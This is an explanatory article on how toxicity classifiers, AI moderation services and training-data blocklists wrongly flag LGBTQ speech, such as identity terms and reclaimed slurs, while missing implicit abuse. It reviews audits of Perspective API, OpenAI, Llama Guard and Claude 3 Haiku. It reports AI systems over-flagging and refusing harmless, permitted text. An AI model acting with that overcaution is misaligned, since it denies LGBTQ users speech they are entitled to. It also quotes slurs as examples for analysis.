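# How filters meant to stop anti-LGBTQ abuse block LGBTQ users

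## What a moderation filter does and the two ways it can fail

Social media platforms, publishers and AI developers use automated filters to find hateful and harassing text, including abuse of lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer (LGBTQ) people. These filters often flag what LGBTQ people write, too. A filter may flag a post because it contains the word "gay", because its author uses an old insult affectionately among friends, or because the software classifies a description of queer life as sexual material. Filters also miss real abuse, so the same filter may be both too strict and too lax.

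A filter overblocks when it flags, removes, hides or refuses content that its rules allow, and underblocks when it lets through content that they forbid. Identifying either error requires knowing the rules, which differ between platforms. One platform may allow a slur in a joke between friends, while another bans the word outright.

### From text to score to action

Many of these filters are classifiers, statistical models that learn from human-labelled examples to estimate how likely a new text is to belong to a category such as "toxic" or "hateful". The estimate is a number between 0 and 1. One well-known classifier is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service also scores insults, profanity,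 threats, sexual explicitness and attacks on identity separately. A toxicity score of 0.8 is an estimate that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. The score does not measure severity, so a mildly rude remark that everyone recognises as rude can score higher than a vicious one in polite or coded language.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the filter treats an item as a violation. Moderation API, a company that sells such filters, defines it in its documentation as the cutoff at which a flag switches from false to true. Researchers who work with Perspective scores usually set it between 0.5 and 0.7. An operator can attach different actions to different scores. *Scoring System*, a guide from another vendor, Protecto, lists a warning to the user for toxicity scores above 0.6, a block for those above 0.85, and human review for identity-attack scores above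 0.5.

Large platforms use both software and human reviewers to moderate posts. Meta's *How technology detects violations* describes software that automatically removes most violating posts on Facebook and Instagram, often before anyone has seen them, and sends other suspect posts to review teams. Meta also lets the software settle user reports that it can analyse, so a complaint may never reach a person. A platform can hide a post or show it to fewer people instead of removing it, and the author may never find out.

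Thresholds are policy choices, and companies change them. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). For less severe violations, the company would wait for a user's report before acting. A higher threshold should reduce overblocking and increase underblocking, by amounts that depend on how well the scores separate abuse from other content.

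Filters are most familiar as checks on users' posts, but they are also used in three other places. AI developers filter training data, the text from which a language model learns. OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), a tool for doing this, by default keeps text with a Perspective score of up to 0.5 and drops the rest. Nobody appeals these decisions because nobody outside the project sees them. Other filters check what a user types into a chatbot or what the chatbot produces. Salesforce's *Access Models API with Apex*, a guide for business developers, describes a system that automatically scores generated text and gives the developer a flag and a score to act on as they choose. Some companies screen text with a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a text breaks a safety policy. A chatbot can also decline to answer without any separate filter. This refusal counts as overblocking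 when the chatbot's own rules allow the request.

### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical set of 100 posts that all contain the same slur, careful readers find 20 abusive and 80 harmless. The base rate, the share of the set that is abusive, is therefore 20%. A filter flags 18 of the abusive posts and 40 of the harmless ones. The 40 harmless posts it flags are false positives, and the two abusive posts it misses are false negatives.

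| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless posts that the filter flags | 40 of 80, or 50% |
| False-negative rate | Share of abusive posts that the filter misses | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are abusive | 18 of 58, or 31% |
| Recall | Share of abusive posts that the filter flags | 18 of 20, or 90% |
| Accuracy | Share of all posts on which the filter is right | 58 of 100, or 58% |
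| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.46 |

(The number of posts the filter flags and the number it classifies correctly are both 58 by coincidence.) F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low. Researchers often compute it twice, once with the abusive posts as the target and once with the harmless ones, and report the mean of the two as "macro F1", which here would be 0.56.

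Two more measures are common in this field. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. It is 0.23 between the filter and the readers above.

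Suppose the operator now raises the threshold, and the filter flags 12 of the abusive posts and 20 of the harmless ones. The false-positive rate falls from 50% to 25%, while the false-negative rate rises from 10% to 40%. Whether this is an improvement depends on who is harmed by each kind of error, so it can't be judged from a single figure such as accuracy (now 72%).

### Identity terms, slurs and what people do with them

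The example relied on readers being able to sort the posts. To do so, they must tell apart several uses of language that share many of the same words.

An identity term is a neutral word for a group or its members, as in "my sister is transgender". A slur is a word whose standard use is to derogate people for belonging to a group, as when someone shouts the f-word at a gay couple. But people also write slurs for other reasons. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) collected tweets by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and turned them into templates with a blank where the slur had been. In one tweet, the writer says a stranger called them the slur that day, which is quotation. A sentence such as "the f-word was already an insult in the 1950s" discusses a slur without applying it to anyone.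 Counter-speech answers or condemns abuse, often by repeating it, as when another user tells "straight creators" to stop putting the word in their edgy shows. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the target group use to express pride, solidarity or identity. One user does this by using the slur as the group's name when calling friendships between its older and younger members "soooo important". These categories overlap. Dorn and colleagues class the tweet about straight creators as both counter-speech and discussion of a slur.

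A slur can still offend when it is quoted. *The Challenge from Non-Derogatory Uses of Slurs* (Cepollaro and Zeman, 2020) surveys a long dispute over whether quotation marks or "she said that" remove a slur's offensiveness. Some philosophers hold that the sound of the word is enough to offend, whatever the words around it. In studies reviewed in *The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument* (Zeman, 2025), participants rated slurs in reported speech as less offensive than slurs used directly, but still offensive.

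*The Instability of Slurs* (Davis and McCready, 2020) distinguishes offence, which comes from the history and attitudes that a word calls up in the listener, from derogation, which depends on what the listener infers about the speaker's attitude and intentions. A score built on readers' reactions, like Perspective's, is closer to a measure of offence, whereas a rule against attacking people for their sexuality or gender is about derogation. A filter may therefore correctly estimate that many readers would be offended by a post and still overblock it.

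### How people reclaim a slur

Philosophers of language disagree about what happens to a slur when its targets reclaim it. *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) compares Robin Jeshion's account with its main rival. Jeshion thinks the word acquires a new meaning. A few speakers break the existing convention, others imitate them, and in time a second convention joins or replaces the old one. This can take a long time, and meanwhile the word has both meanings.

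Jeshion distinguishes two forms of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of the group use the word openly and sincerely as a name for themselves, and present it to everyone else as a fitting one. "Queer" is the standard example. It was a common and harmful slur when activists took it up in the 1980s and early 1990s. At the 1990 Gay Pride parade in New York, people handed out "Queers Read This", a flyer by members of the activist group Queer Nation that urged readers to adopt the word as a form of resistance. Most people now use it as an umbrella term, though the activists did not mean it as a synonym for "gay and lesbian", and some people still use it as an insult.

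In insular reclamation, members of the group use the word, with irony at first, to express camaraderie in the face of shared hostility, but outsiders may not use it. Jeshion's example is the n-word. The f-word seems closer to this pattern than "queer" does. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) adopt Jeshion's distinction in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* and describe how casual homophobia made the f-word acceptable in entertainment in the early 2000s, until advocacy in the mid-2010s drew attention to its harm. A filter that treats all LGBTQ slurs alike therefore ignores the difference between "queer", which now appears in the names of academic journals, and the f-word, which people still shout from cars.

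Claudia Bianchi's echoic account doesn't require a slur to change its meaning, at least at first. In her example, two gay friends, Al and Bob, are discussing a new colleague, and Al says he is sure Tom is a "faggot". Al is echoing other people's view that gay men deserve contempt and making plain that he rejects it. Irony works in the same way. Al also seems to be making a straightforward claim about Tom, but Bianchi answers that he commits himself to the neutral part, that Tom is gay, and not to the contempt. Jeshion objects that a person who proudly calls herself queer need not be mocking anybody, so echo cannot explain pride reclamation.

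Jusińska argues that the two accounts fit together because pragmatic mechanisms such as echo bring about the change of meaning that Jeshion describes. This seems right. Cepollaro and Zeman point out that, on the echoic view, a speaker could in principle reclaim a slur on a single occasion, without a whole community's help. A classifier trained on past posts would have few or no examples of such a use, which would make it hard to recognize.

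Most scholars restrict reclamation to members of the target group. Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022), in *Who Reclaims Slurs?*, argue that this is only an approximation, because outsiders sometimes succeed under special circumstances. Marra, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *How is the reclamation of slurs perceived in Italian?*, build on their distinction between belonging to a community and being appropriately related to it, as an ally who campaigns for LGBT+ rights might be. They asked 279 people in an online survey who could legitimately reclaim anti-LGBT+ slurs. Of the 132 LGBT+ respondents, 98 chose several answers, and all 98 accepted use within a restricted circle, typically LGBT+ people and close allies. Of the 34 who chose only one answer, 47% reserved the words for LGBT+ people, and the rest split evenly between "anyone" and "no one". Among the 54 non-LGBT+ respondents who chose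 only one answer, "anyone" was the most common, at 46%.

The researchers recruited through their own academic and personal networks, and the sample leans towards northern Italy, so these percentages can't be generalised to the whole country. They still suggest that the community has no single rule that a filter could apply.

### Why the author matters

Bianchi's account gives a good reason why the same sentence can be harmless from one author and abusive from another. An ironic use works only if the audience can tell that the speaker rejects the contempt, and belonging to the target group is strong evidence of that. A straight colleague who repeats Al's remark may reject the contempt just as firmly, but a stranger who overhears has little reason to think so. Popa-Wyatt, in *Reclamation*, emphasizes power instead. A slur casts its target in a subordinate role and the speaker in a dominant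 one, which fails when members of the target group apply the word to themselves.

On social media, nearly everyone who reads a post is a stranger it was not addressed to. Zeman discusses an argument by Alba Moreno Zurita and Eduardo Pérez-Navarro that slurs are always derogatory when speakers do not know their audience well enough to predict its reaction. They add that even careful private use makes a slur more likely to be used in such settings. They conclude that there is always a moral reason against using a slur, which the speaker must weigh, but they do not call for a general ban. Ernie Lepore and Luvell Anderson treat slurs as prohibited words but make an exception for members of the target group who reclaim them, so one can take a strict view of slurs and still support treating in-group authors differently.

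Dorn and colleagues had annotators, all transgender or non-binary, label each text twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets (an in-group author) and once assuming the author did not (an out-group author). Identity does not decide every case, since a gay man can use the f-slur to humiliate another gay man, and a straight journalist can quote it in a court report. An author's identity is also hard to establish from a post. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) look for clues in users' profiles, such as pronouns and community symbols, but treat these only as context, not as proof of who someone is.

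A filter that reads only the words lacks even those clues, so it gives a sentence the same score no matter who wrote it. If the rule allows the sentence from one author but not another, the filter will misjudge one of the two posts wherever the threshold is set.

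## Commercial moderation services, from Perspective API to the 2025 audits

Most websites don't build their own filters. They use an API (an interface that lets one program use another over the internet) to send each comment to another company's classifier, which returns scores or a yes-or-no flag. Jigsaw's free Perspective API, launched in 2017, became the best-known of these services. Its customers included the New York Times and Vox Media. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) puts its traffic in 2021 at 500 million requests a day. Researchers also adopted Perspective scores as a standard measure of toxicity, so any bias in the scores carried over into their results.

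### How a classifier learns that "gay" signals toxicity

For *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw and Google trained a toxicity classifier on comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that contained words such as "gay".

The cause lay in the training data. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing the word was six times as likely to be toxic as one picked at random. If one comment in ten is toxic, then six in ten comments containing "gay" are toxic. A classifier is trained to match human labels, and a word that appears so often in comments labelled "toxic" helps it predict them. The labellers had presumably objected to the insult, but the classifier received one label for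 the whole comment and could associate every word in it with toxicity. It would have needed many more harmless comments about gay people to learn that the word itself wasn't toxic. A classifier can learn this association even if the labellers aren't prejudiced and every label is correct.

The researchers measured the effect with about 77,000 test sentences, which they generated by putting identity terms into fixed templates, producing pairs such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". Only the identity term differs within a pair, so it must account for any difference in score. Half of the sentences were abusive, because otherwise a classifier could pass the test by labeling every sentence harmless.

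As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the affected terms, taken from Wikipedia articles, until comments with each term were about as likely to be toxic as comments in general. They then summed the gaps between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. This total fell by just over a quarter, and the same total for false negatives fell by about a sixth. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary comments. Adding the same amount of random text did not help, so the improvement came from the balance rather than the extra data.

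This was a real improvement and did not lead to more missed abuse, but most of the gap remained. The added sentences were encyclopedia prose, which is not how people talk about themselves, and the test sentences were only about five words long.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

For *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score the toxicity of about 114,000 tweets. They compared 80 drag queens who had appeared on the television show RuPaul's Drag Race with Donald Trump, Michelle Obama and several prominent white nationalists, including David Duke. The drag queens' average scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 and the white nationalists' from 0.21 to 0.29, while Trump averaged 0.22. Some drag queens therefore scored higher than every white nationalist in the study, though others scored lower than all of them.

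This is partly because individual words scored high, with "gay" alone receiving 0.76 and "lesbian" 0.61. Drag queens also insult one another playfully and swear a lot. White nationalists can argue for racial separation in polite language, and had good reason to do so on Twitter, where they might have lost their accounts for cruder posts.

Hartmann and colleagues slightly overstate the study's findings when they cite it as demonstrating that Perspective systematically overblocks LGBTQ communities. Nobody labelled the tweets as harmful or harmless, so the study has no false-positive rate. All the averages are below the thresholds researchers usually choose, and averages don't show how many tweets would have exceeded those thresholds. Some high scores may also have been right by Perspective's own definition, which covers rudeness as well as hatred. The study does show that a website could not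 have used these scores to rank accounts by how hateful they were.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw has announced, with little explanation, that Perspective will shut down after 2026. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) quote a line from its website about "setting our sights on new challenges" as AI capabilities evolve. They see the closure as part of a broader move from classifiers to language models that apply a written policy, and name OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and Meta's Llama Guard 3 among the likely successors.

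Hartmann and colleagues had warned of something like this. They noted that Jigsaw was communicating less with the public, and that small organisations that depend on a large company's moderation service are exposed to changes in the company's priorities. With the closure, researchers will also lose an unusually open service. Of the five services Hartmann and colleagues examined, only Perspective came with information on the sources of its training data, detailed advice on thresholds and a discussion of its limits.

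### Five services and five million queries

Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective alongside Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and OpenAI's moderation service. They had no access to the underlying models, so they could only send in text and record the results. They did this more than five million times between March and August 2024.

The texts came from four public datasets in which people had already labelled what was hateful. Civil Comments contains fairly long reader comments, and HateXplain contains short posts with a lot of open abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen is mostly machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs or swearing. The table gives the error rates for all target groups combined.

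| Service | Error | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | False positives | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| | False negatives | 8.1% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 51.9% |
| Google | False positives | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| | False negatives | 1.8% | 4.0% | 22.4% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | False positives | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| | False negatives | 28.1% | 10.3% | 42.0% | 63.9% |
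| OpenAI | False positives | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| | False negatives | 25.6% | 8.9% | 53.4% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | False positives | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |
| | False negatives | 20.9% | 20.6% | 55.0% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably wrong. The paper also gives an accuracy of 70.3% for that test, in which half of the sentences were hateful. With a false-positive rate of 5.6%, that accuracy implies that the service missed about 54% of the hateful sentences. The other four services' ToxiGen figures are consistent with each other.

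Every service was strict in some cases and lax in others. Perspective flagged almost none of the harmless sentences in ToxiGen and missed three quarters of the hateful ones, but in HateXplain it flagged 42% of the harmless posts. Its excellent results on Civil Comments may overstate its accuracy, because Jigsaw, which built Perspective, also published that dataset. Google's service was the most heavy-handed, but it still missed more than a third of the hate in ToxiGen.

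Some of these errors come from the threshold. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, but most of the hateful sentences still scored below the threshold, so a website could have caught more of them by lowering it. On HateXplain, Perspective's AUC was 0.70. Google's was 0.52, which is barely better than guessing, and an operator can't fix that by changing the threshold.

For individual groups, the researchers compare services by pinned AUC, a version of AUC computed on a test set that is half text about the group and half a general sample. On Civil Comments, text about LGBTQIA+ people had the lowest value of any group for Amazon (0.85), OpenAI (0.72) and Perspective (0.86). Google and Microsoft scored lower, at 0.60. On ToxiGen, the values ranged from 0.86 for OpenAI to 0.49 for Microsoft, about the same as random guessing. But on HateXplain, LGBTQIA+ text had the highest value of any group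 for Amazon (0.90), Google (0.83) and OpenAI (0.95). The HateXplain and ToxiGen samples each contained fewer than 500 texts about LGBTQIA+ people, so small differences between groups mean little.

Pinned AUC also does not show which kind of error is responsible. Hartmann and colleagues write that the services tend to overblock speech related to Black and LGBTQIA+ people and underblock implicit hate, "especially against LGBTQIA+ individuals". Their other experiments support the first claim well. The second is plausible, given how much implicit hate the services missed in general, but the "especially" is harder to defend, because when the researchers discuss false-negative rates for each group, they single out disabled, Asian and Latinx people as the least protected.

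### Swapping one word

Comparing groups across datasets can mislead because the posts about one group may be harder to judge than the posts about another. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they changed only the identity term. They took template sentences from Dixon and posts from HateXplain, replaced "gay" with "straight", "Muslim" with "Christian" and so on, and recorded how much the score changed. This gave them 25,738 pairs of template sentences, more than half of them about LGBTQIA+ people, and 9,190 pairs of posts.

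Across all the services and both sets of text, LGBTQIA+ terms raised scores more than any other group's terms did. "Being LGBTQIA+ is fun" averaged 0.31 across the services, compared with 0.25 for "Being straight is fun". The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, far more than the 0.05 for the umbrella term "LGBTQIA+". An increase of 0.24 can raise a sentence's score from 0.3, which few websites would act on, past a threshold of 0.5.

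The swaps changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones. An abusive sentence already scores near the maximum, so one more suspicious word can't add much, while a friendly sentence's score has more room to rise. The bias therefore mostly affects speech that the filter should allow.

Dixon and colleagues had explained the problem and published a partial remedy six years before these results, and Hartmann and colleagues were surprised that developers had apparently not done more. The data they used suggests one reason the problem persists. Of the HateXplain posts that contained one of the neutral identity terms on their list, 85% were labeled hate speech. A new classifier trained on posts like these will learn to associate those terms with hate speech too.

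The comparison is a bit crude for some terms. The researchers paired "trans" and "queer" with "straight", although a trans person can be straight and "straight" has many meanings unrelated to sexuality. This could distort the size of the effect for those words but is unlikely to explain a shift as large as the one for "gay".

### Which words drive the score

In the third experiment, the researchers used SHAP values to examine individual mistakes. SHAP divides a text's score among its words, using a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The researchers blanked out different combinations of words, sent each version to the service, and calculated each word's average contribution to the score. This takes so many queries that they did it only for the false positives and false negatives from HateXplain and ToxiGen.

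Identity terms were often the words that contributed most to false positives. "Gay" was among the top five for OpenAI on ToxiGen and for Google, Microsoft and Perspective on HateXplain. "Homosexuality" was on Amazon's list, and "queer" was on Perspective's, which also included "terrorist". Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 were identity terms. Pleasant words contributed to false negatives by lowering the score. "Lucky" was among the words with the most effect for OpenAI, Google and Perspective, as was "brave" for Amazon.

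Reliance on individual words helps to explain how the same filter can block LGBTQ users and miss abuse aimed at them. Such a filter might flag "proud to be gay" because "gay" raises the score, yet pass "brave parents keep those people away from their kids" because "brave" lowers it. The second sentence attacks gay people without naming them, so it lacks the word most likely to raise its score.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Their agreement on the subset that both coded independently was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.6.

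| Type of error | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of false positives** | | | | | |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Other harmless use of a slur or swear word | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| **Share of false negatives** | | | | | |
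| Implicit hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |
| Target named by an unfamiliar term | 15% | 8% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| Hate in positive words | 4% | 9% | 8% | 6% | 8% |

These figures are shares of each service's mistakes across all groups, not error rates. Perspective's low share for neutral mentions suggests that Jigsaw's work on the problem had some effect. Its zero share for reclaimed slurs may not mean that Perspective handles them well, because a machine-written sentence has no author who could belong to the group, and the readers did not know who had written the posts in HateXplain. They may well have put some reclaimed slurs in the next category, where Perspective has the highest share.

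The readers also disagreed with the original labels fairly often. They judged 13% of Perspective's false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful, and were unsure about another 11% and 13%, respectively. The error rates for these datasets are therefore less precise than reported.

### How much more often than average?

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024) studied only overblocking, testing whether services flag harmless text about certain groups more often than harmless text in general. They tested Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Meta's Llama Guard 2, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a general-purpose language model that they ran with a moderation prompt from Anthropic's examples.

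The first version of the study used about 575,000 texts. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title, with about 568,000 texts and a better method of identifying texts about men. The new method was right 93% of the time, up from 77%. Several figures changed as a result, but the figure for Perspective and LGBT text did not.

More than 95% of the texts are short posts and comments, including Dixon's template sentences. The rest are mainly plot summaries of films and television episodes, which the researchers added because film and television writers increasingly use AI tools with such filters built in. They treated a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for teenagers. An earlier audit by Mahomed and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter flagged many summaries of popular American shows.

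For each of nine groups, the researchers divided the group's false-positive rate by the rate for all harmless texts in the dataset. If a service flags 20% of all harmless texts and 27% of those about LGBT people, the ratio is 1.35. A ratio of 1 means the group fares no worse than average. Perspective and Google return scores rather than flags, so for them the researchers divided the median score of the group's harmless texts by the median for all harmless texts. OpenAI returns both, so it has two ratios per group.

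| Service | Basis | LGBT, posts | White, posts | LGBT, mostly plots | Men, mostly plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Scores | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| Google | Scores | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| OpenAI | Scores | 0.68 | 3.13 | 0.25 | 1.79 |
| OpenAI | Flags | 1.35 | 2.04 | 1.64 | 5.05 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Flags | 1.42 | 2.33 | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Flags | 0.92 | 1.97 | 1.32 | 2.96 |

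Perspective's highest ratio for any group was 1.58, for posts about LGBT people. Proebsting and colleagues take this as a good result, since every other service had a ratio of about 2 or more for at least one group, and they credit Jigsaw's long attention to the issue. The ratio means that the typical harmless text about LGBT people scores 58% higher than the typical harmless text overall, not that Perspective wrongly flags LGBT text 58% more often. If typical scores are low, both texts may be well under any threshold.

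In the two rows for OpenAI, the result depends on the measure. Harmless posts about LGBT people do better than average by its scores, with a ratio of 0.68, but worse than average by its flags, with a ratio of 1.35. Most of these posts evidently score very low, while a minority score high enough to be flagged without affecting the median. Perspective's ratios are therefore not comparable with those of services that return flags, and its good results may be partly due to the measure.

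A ratio also doesn't show how much a service flags overall. Claude 3 Haiku's ratio of 0.92 looks better than Llama Guard's 1.42, but Claude flagged about 30% of all harmless posts and Llama Guard about 20%. Multiplying each service's ratio by its overall rate gives a false-positive rate for LGBT posts of about 28% for both. (Claude's 30% comes from the first version of the paper. The published version gives 60%, which can't be right because it would put the rate for posts about white people above 100%.)

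### Why men and white people have high ratios

Some of the highest ratios were for groups that are not marginalised. For posts, Llama Guard and Claude had their highest ratios for text about white people. For the mostly film and television texts, OpenAI and Claude had theirs for text about men, and Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts about men.

These ratios concern text about a group, which is often not written by its members. A post tagged "white", for example, is frequently part of an argument about race. The researchers read 50 of each service's false positives from the posts and found biased speech against a named group in 23 of the 50 for OpenAI and 18 of the 50 for Llama Guard. The original labellers had not considered these posts toxic, but the services' own rules against hate may well forbid some of them. If so, the services were right to flag those posts,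 and the high ratios are partly an artefact of the labels.

Violence probably explains much of the result for men. In the samples of 50 false positives from the plot-summary set, 32 of Claude's, 30 of Google's and 29 of OpenAI's were about violence, such as shootings and murder investigations. If shows about men contain more violence, their ratio will be high even if gender has no effect on what the service flags. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of gender and violence. Some subsets are also very small. One ratio of 78, for television episodes about Christianity, is based on a single flagged summary.

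Google's figures have a different problem, because its service scores text for topics such as health, politics and religion as well as for insults and threats, and the researchers used whichever score was highest. A summary of a film about Judaism that scores high for "religion and belief" counts against Google, although a website would have no reason to remove it. This probably accounts for much of Google's ratio of 3.58 for non-Christian religions.

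The plot summaries show no consistent pattern for LGBT text. OpenAI's flag ratio is lower for LGBT text (1.64) than for text about straight people (1.98), while Claude's is higher (1.32 versus 0.71). Both kinds of text are often flagged for sexual content, perhaps because people mention sexual orientation mostly in stories about romance.

Two further analyses strengthen the case for a specific bias. The first used regression to estimate the effect of each group tag, holding constant the other tags, the length of the text and the presence of slurs. The LGBT tag raised the odds of wrongly flagging a harmless text by about two thirds for OpenAI and roughly doubled them for Llama Guard, but had no clear effect for Claude. It raised Perspective's score for a harmless text by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

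The second was a return to Dixon's template sentences, in which only the identity term varies. Here, Perspective's ratio for LGBT terms was 3.6, the highest of any group, followed by disability at 2.9 and straight people at 2.3. Perspective's developers had discovered the problem and written these sentences to detect it, yet the service still had it in 2024. OpenAI had trained its filter on similar templates, and its ratio was zero or close to it for most groups but 3.59 for LGBT terms. This is a minor failure in absolute terms, because the filter wrongly flagged only 79 of 7,400 harmless LGBT sentences, or about 1%. But it suggests that the association between these words and toxicity is harder to remove than most.

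Proebsting and colleagues deliberately left missed abuse out of their study, so a filter that flagged nothing would look harmless. Their results are best read alongside those of Hartmann and colleagues, who found that Perspective, the service with the lowest worst-case ratio here, missed more than half of the hateful text in both SBIC and ToxiGen.

### What has changed since the tests

Both teams ran their tests in 2024, and most of the products have changed since then. Perspective is closing. OpenAI released Omni-Moderation in September 2024, a few weeks after Hartmann and colleagues finished. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, before the audit began, and plans to retire it in 2027 in favour of the newer Azure AI Content Safety. Meta has replaced Llama Guard 2, and OctoAI, the company through which the researchers used it, has shut down. Anthropic has released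 several generations of models since Claude 3 Haiku. Amazon did not disclose which version of its model it used, so customers could not easily tell whether it had changed.

The exact error rates are therefore out of date, but newer systems do not necessarily make fewer mistakes. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and language models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and found that the verdict on a text depended heavily on the system. According to a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more about sexual orientation than about some other characteristics. They disagreed about sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful regardless of context, while others judged the sentence by its positive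 sentiment.

It isn't obvious which of them is right without knowing who wrote the sentence. Chance and Chang tested four of the newer moderation systems and four general-purpose models on posts that use slurs in reclaimed or derogatory ways. None of the eight reliably matched the judgment of the communities concerned.

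## Filtered training data and language models trained to avoid toxic text

A language model learns to predict the next word by training on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, which contains a lot of pornography and abuse. To keep a model from repeating this material, developers can remove offensive pages before training. They can also steer the model away from toxic text after training, a method researchers call detoxification. Both approaches depend on word lists or on classifiers like those in the previous section, which tend to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity. The resulting model may be worse at handling harmless text that is about queer people or written in their slang.

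Researchers ran the main experiments in 2021, on models that are tiny by current standards, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested newer filters.

### The C4 blocklist

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of English web text that Google used to train its T5 model. Its makers started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed fragments, placeholder text and pages in other languages. They also removed every page that contained any entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", a public list of about 400 entries. This rule applied regardless of how the writer used the word.

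Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist cut the number of pages by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, and the number of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The pages it removed were on average more than three times as long as those it kept, presumably because a long page, such as a forum thread or a memoir, has more chances to include a listed word.

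To find which groups the blocklist affected most, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 identity terms and calculated each term's pointwise mutual information with removal. This is the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than they would if they were unrelated. "Lesbian" and "gay" had some of the highest values, above the terms for racial and religious groups. The measure ranks the terms but does not show what percentage of pages about gay people the blocklist removed, and Dodge and colleagues do not report that figure.

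The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Only 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual, so most of the removed pages that mentioned these words were the kind the blocklist was meant to catch. The sample is small, and either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. Both figures are shares of the removed pages, so they are not false-positive rates.

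Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 pages that the blocklist had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and only 31% of the pages fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Some of the other clusters were hate speech, but others were about medicine, religion, gaming or infant care. The filter also affected T5's vocabulary, which Google built from the filtered text. As a result, T5 has no single token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex". Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists to filter web text.

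### Which words the lists contain

Neither "gay" nor "lesbian" was on the C4 blocklist. *Revisiting Queer Minorities in Lexicons* (Ramesh, Kumar and KhudaBukhsh, 2022) searched twelve published lists of "inappropriate" words for 115 queer-related terms, 87 of which it classed as neutral and 28 as pejorative. The C4 blocklist contained five of the pejorative terms and none of the neutral ones.

Any harmless page about lesbians that the filter removed must therefore have contained some other listed word, such as a slur the writer was quoting or an anatomical term in health advice. The list also lacked 23 of the 28 pejorative terms, so an abusive page that used only those 23 would have stayed in the training data. Adding them would have caught more abuse but also removed more pages on which queer people quote or reclaim those words.

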